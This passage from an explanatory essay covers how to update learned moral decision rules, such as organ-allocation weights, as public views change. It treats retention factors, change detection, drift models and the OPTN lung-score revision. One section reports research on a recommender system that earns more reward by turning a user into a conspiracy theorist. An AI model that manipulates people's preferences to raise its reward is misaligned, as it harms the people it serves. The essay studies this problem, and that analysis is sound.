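When a feature such as drinking becomes unacceptable to use, asking the old questions again may be misleading, because showing people each patient's drinking encourages them to consider it. The decision to exclude drinking may also come from a law or an ethics board, whose principles take precedence over the learned rule. The quickest repair is to set the weight on drinking to zero and keep the other weights. Refitting the old answers without drinking could be worse, because part of people's disapproval of drinking might then be captured by the weights on related features.

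### How quickly to forget old answers

The simplest way to account for people changing their minds is to repeat the whole survey every few years and discard the old answers. Everyone's answers then come from the same period, but if norms change soon after a survey, the rule stays out of date until the next one.

A developer who collects answers continuously can use a moving window, fitting the model only to answers from, say, the last 20 months. The developer can also keep all the answers but reduce the influence of older ones by multiplying each answer's term in the log-likelihood by $\gamma^a$, where $a$ is the answer's age in periods and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the retention factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, an answer loses a tenth of its remaining weight every period. The log-likelihood stays concave, so fitting the model is no harder than before.

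Suppose that support for an option has long been 60% and suddenly falls to 40%. After $k$ periods, the estimate with fading weights will average

$$0.4+0.2\,\gamma^k$$

This reaches 50% when $\gamma^k=1/2$, when the old answers have lost half their influence. The rule therefore reverses after one half-life, whatever the retention factor.

A short half-life lets the rule adapt quickly but makes it depend on fewer answers. With $n$ answers per period and support near 50%, the standard error of the estimate is about

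$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}}$$

The table uses 10 answers per period. Its last column gives the approximate chance, in any one period, that the estimate is below 50% even though support has stayed at 60%.

| Retention factor | Half-life | Standard error | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 periods | 0.036 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 period | 0.09 | 13% |

The second rule would adapt to the real change almost at once, but it would also choose the wrong option in about one period in eight when nothing had changed. The developer can avoid this trade-off only by collecting more answers. With 100 answers per period, a factor of 0.5 gives a standard error of 0.029, which is lower than the slower rule's standard error with 10 answers.

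A moving window has the same trade-off. It must cover 19 periods to match the standard error of fading weights with a factor of 0.9. If support falls from 60% to 40%, the window takes 9.5 periods to reverse, compared with 6.6 for fading weights. If support falls only to 48%, the window is slightly faster, at about 16 periods compared with 17, because it eventually discards the old answers completely.

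Under change detection, the developer keeps the rule fixed until answers to the anchor questions shift by more than chance would explain, then collects new answers and discards those from before the change. This avoids constant small revisions, but each added anchor raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer who tests 20 anchors a year at the 5% level will get one false alarm a year on average. Testing each at the 0.25% level reduces this to one every 20 years. However, with two separate samples of 1,000 people, support would then have to shift by about 6.8 percentage points to trigger a revision, compared with 4.4 at the 5% level.

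The developer can also model the change itself. For a single weight, the simplest version is

$$\beta_t=\beta_{t-1}+\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is a random step with an average of zero. The computer estimates the weight and the typical size of the steps together. For an overall percentage, this approach eventually gives the same estimate as fading weights with a suitable retention factor, so choosing a factor implies a belief about how fast views move. With 10 answers per period, 0.9 is the best factor if support typically moves about 1.7 percentage points per period. A factor of 0.5 is best only if it moves about 11 points, which would be extraordinary for a moral attitude measured monthly.

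A drifting model can let the weight on drinking change faster than the weight on years of life gained, which a single retention factor can't do. It can also let the average of a distribution shared by many people drift, so new answers from some people help update everyone's models. But the models of people who haven't changed their minds will then shift too, unless those people answer again.

### Tests of fading weights on language models

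In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) gave older judgements less weight when training language models directly on pairwise judgements, without first fitting a separate reward model. They assumed a Bradley–Terry model whose scores can change over time, and trained the language models to match current preferences.

The first experiment used simulated preferences over 100 periods, with 20 comparisons in each. The true weights stayed fixed for the first third, rotated gradually by 90 degrees during the second, and stayed fixed again in the last. Fading weights and a moving window both predicted the final preferences much better than ordinary training, which treats old and new judgements alike. The window eventually did about as well as fading weights but needed more training steps. Retention factors from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy, probably because the preferences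 had been stable for 34 periods before the test, which was long enough for even the slower factors to adjust.

Son and colleagues then trained Llama-2, a language model from 2023, on judgements with several kinds of artificial change:

| Simulated change | Accuracy with fading weights compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions move gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Above 60%, against about 55% |
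| Judgements switch suddenly from one automated judge to another | Up to 20 points higher |
| Judgements move gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points higher |
| No change | About the same |

(As printed, the formula for the gradual move from helpfulness to safety has the two shares the wrong way round, which would make the preferences jump twice. This is probably a misprint.)

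Fading the weights of older judgements helped most when the switch came late and reversed most of the judgements. In one test, the switch came at period 81 of 100, so only 20% of the judgements reflected the new preferences. With the retention factor of 0.95 that Son and colleagues used, that 20% had about 65% of the total weight. Adding the date of each judgement to the model's prompt made no meaningful difference.

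Real moral change may be harder to follow than these simulations suggest. For the sudden switches between helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues calculated the retention factor from the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. Their theoretical guarantee also assumes a known limit on how far preferences move in total. Even if that limit is known, halving the guaranteed maximum loss takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under standard results for fixed preferences.

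### When the rule shapes people's judgements

All these procedures treat people's answers as independent of the rule, but people may come to accept whatever their hospital already does. Suppose 52% of people think that a patient with children should get priority, and that each year 2% of those who disagree with the hospital's rule come to accept it. If the hospital gives such patients priority, support will rise to 61% after ten years.

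But when true support is 52%, a survey of 500 people finds a majority on the other side about 18% of the time. If that happened, the hospital would adopt the opposite rule, and support for giving parents priority would fall to 42%. Whichever rule the hospital adopted, a new survey would seem to show that it had chosen correctly.

The problem is worse if developers reward a system for satisfying people later, because the system can then earn more reward by changing their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans more than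 two steps ahead.

Training the system on Bob's initial preferences doesn't reliably solve this. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the system periodically may not help either, because he may ask for more of the same.

A linear rule for allocating kidneys doesn't plan ahead, so it has no incentive to influence anyone. Any influence it had would come from people getting used to its decisions. An incentive to influence people could appear if a developer repeatedly adjusted the rule to raise its approval ratings, or trained a chatbot to explain its decisions in whatever way made patients happiest.

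A developer can measure the rule's influence on people's judgements by introducing it in some regions first and surveying people everywhere. If support for a policy rises from 50% to 62% where hospitals use the rule, and from 50% to 55% elsewhere, the rule may account for about seven of the 12 points. This could be an underestimate, because people elsewhere may read about the rule in the news. The developer should also keep the original answers and avoid telling respondents, before they choose, what the current rule would do.

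Subtracting the seven points from later surveys would be a mistake if those points came from people learning something. Someone who feared that priority for parents would leave childless patients to die might change their mind after seeing that it rarely did. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that if Bob's story were about something other than conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe an influence that most people would welcome.

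Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, model voting in a group whose choices affect its members' later preferences. Their running example is MoveOn, an online advocacy organisation in which campaigning for one cause affects which cause members want next. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which each action earns a reward and affects the probabilities of the next state. The state is the current preference profile, meaning every member's ranking of the alternatives, and the action is the alternative the group chooses, so a plan that assigns an action to every state is a voting rule. After each choice, every member's ranking changes with probabilities that depend on their current ranking and the group's choice.

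The designer also specifies what to reward, such as choosing an alternative that beats each of the others by majority vote. A plan that earns the most reward over time might sometimes choose an alternative that everyone likes less than another. Parkes and Procaccia therefore find the best plan among those that always satisfy Pareto optimality or a similar condition. There are about 60 million ways for ten people to rank three alternatives. If everyone's preferences respond to decisions in the same way, the computer only needs to track how many people hold each ranking, which leaves 3,003 cases.

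Pareto optimality gives limited protection against steering, since a plan can satisfy it every time and still gradually move people towards what the designer rewards. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) also discusses cases where applying such conditions does not produce the best long-run result. Parkes and Procaccia assume that the designer knows how people's preferences respond to decisions, but nobody seems to have measured this for organ allocation.

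### Which view the rule should follow

Suppose that a survey finds a lasting change and the rule didn't cause it. It still isn't obvious that the newest view should win. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average, or something else, and they argue that the answer depends on why the preference changed. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a serious weakness in each:

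| Preferences the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system may gain by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | Their earlier objections to being influenced don't count |
| Those the person started with | The person may get stuck with views they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the system | The system can't help them develop better ones |
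| Those they have at each moment, provided the system doesn't change how they develop | Doing nothing may be the only permitted policy |
| Those they have now, ignoring all later effects | The system can still exploit quick forms of influence, such as clickbait |
| One set that somebody has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| All the sets they could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may again be the only permitted policy |

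The last target has an extra problem in a hospital. A donated kidney has to go to somebody, so the hospital would have to compare the new rule with the old one instead of with doing nothing. If the old and new public views differ on who should get the kidney, any change would be worse according to one of them, so the hospital would always keep the old rule.

The argument for following the latest view is that the people now subject to the rule should control it. If they no longer blame patients for drinking, they have no obvious reason to follow a rule set by people who did. But the latest survey may have followed a scandal about a famous patient who drank again after a transplant, and opinion may return to normal within months. Waiting for another survey to confirm the change protects against a temporary shift, but not against a lasting one caused by misinformation.

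Following people's most reflective view would deal with misinformation better. The developer could ask people to decide after they have heard from patients and surgeons, seen the effects of each rule and discussed the arguments. Keswani and colleagues likewise think systems should follow changes in people's judgements that come from exposure and reflection, and ignore those that come from tiredness.

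Somebody has to choose the speakers and decide when people have reflected enough, and a developer could keep organising discussions until one produced the desired result. A partial test is to give separate groups different speakers, see whether they reach the same view, and ask them again months later. The participants will also be better informed than the public, so the public may reject a rule it would have accepted after the same discussions.

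A third approach protects a stable core of the rule from swings in opinion. For example, the hospital could abandon an existing policy only when support falls below 45%, instead of 50%. If support drops from 60% to 40%, fading weights then take two half-lives to change the policy, or about 13 periods with a retention factor of 0.9. Small movements around 50% no longer make the hospital switch back and forth. But if the old policy was unjust, the people it harms have to wait twice as long for relief, and a policy with 46% support could stay in place indefinitely.

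That drawback is easier to justify for protections than for ordinary weights. A ban on considering patients' wealth protects people against a temporary majority, so it makes sense to require strong and repeated support before removing it. The exact weight on years of life gained doesn't protect anyone in particular, so it can be updated to match the latest confirmed view. For disputed questions of fact, or features that few respondents understand, it's worth holding a discussion first. Someone must still decide what belongs in the core, and the public should be able to challenge that decision.

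### A procedure for revising the rule

Outside these projects, the OPTN offers an example of revising a scoring rule in public. In March 2023 it introduced a score that combines several factors to decide who gets donated lungs. According to UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network, a three-month check showed that the share of transplants going to patients with type O blood had unexpectedly fallen. *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy*, an OPTN report, lists 601 type O recipients under the new policy, down from 646 before it, even though lung transplants had increased overall.

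The cause was a mistake in the simulations used to design the score. *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating Scale*, also from the OPTN, explains that the simulations did not exclude incompatible blood types, whereas the real system correctly excluded them. Nobody's values had changed, and asking people again how much blood type should count would not have exposed the mistake.

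If only the developer can start a revision, the developer can ignore inconvenient evidence. An and Du's *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* leaves open the related question of who chooses the principles behind a learned voting rule and how others can contest those choices. One answer is to review the rule on fixed dates and let stakeholders force an earlier review by petition. In the lung case, the network's own monitoring and complaints from the transplant community both helped prompt the revision, as a policy notice from the OPTN (2023) acknowledges.

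Fixing a technical mistake in the rule should require only a demonstration of the fault and a tested correction. For example, the OPTN held a special two-week comment period on its lung allocation change, from 24 August to 7 September. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) gives 22 September as the date of the board meeting, and the change took effect five days later. A claim that norms have changed deserves more time, because it takes a further survey of the fixed panel and fresh samples to distinguish a lasting shift from unsteady answers.

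It also helps to compare people's current priorities with those implicit in the existing rule. The OPTN (2020) did this before replacing its old policy. People in the transplant community gave distance less weight than it had under the old policy, and they balanced fairness and medical benefit more evenly. That difference alone doesn't show that norms had changed, since the old policy may never have matched the community's views.

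To compare the old and new rules, the developer should run both on the same past and invented cases and concentrate on those where they disagree. If the rules choose differently in 40 of 1,000 cases, their overall accuracy may look almost identical. Stakeholders can judge those 40 cases without knowing which rule made which choice. If they prefer the new rule's choice in 28, that is fairly good evidence in its favour, because a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The comparison should also show which groups gain and lose, and whether the new rule reverses any judgement on which nearly everyone agrees.

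Simulations can be wrong, as the lung case showed, so the comparison has to continue after the change. Members of the OPTN's lung committee agreed to check the results one and two months after the correction, and one member asked for a comparison with the models' predictions (OPTN minutes, 2023). A hospital should also keep the old rule ready in case it has to switch back.

**How to treat past decisions.** A hospital can't take back a transplanted kidney, but it can still help patients who are waiting for one. US hospitals used to estimate kidney function with formulas that adjusted for race and could make Black patients' kidneys seem healthier than they were. Some of these patients therefore started accumulating waiting time too late. The OPTN later let hospitals correct these patients' waiting times. *Black kidney candidates are receiving waiting time modifications* reports that patients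 who received a correction gained a median of 1.7 years.

The argument for such corrections is strongest when the old rule was mistaken by the standards of its own time. If instead norms have since changed, the hospital can say that it followed the view people held then, but a patient who lost priority for drinking may still be on the list. At a minimum, the new rule should apply to that patient from the day it takes effect, and any priority based on the old judgement should end. To find such patients, the hospital needs a record of which version of the rule it used for each decision and which features affected the result.
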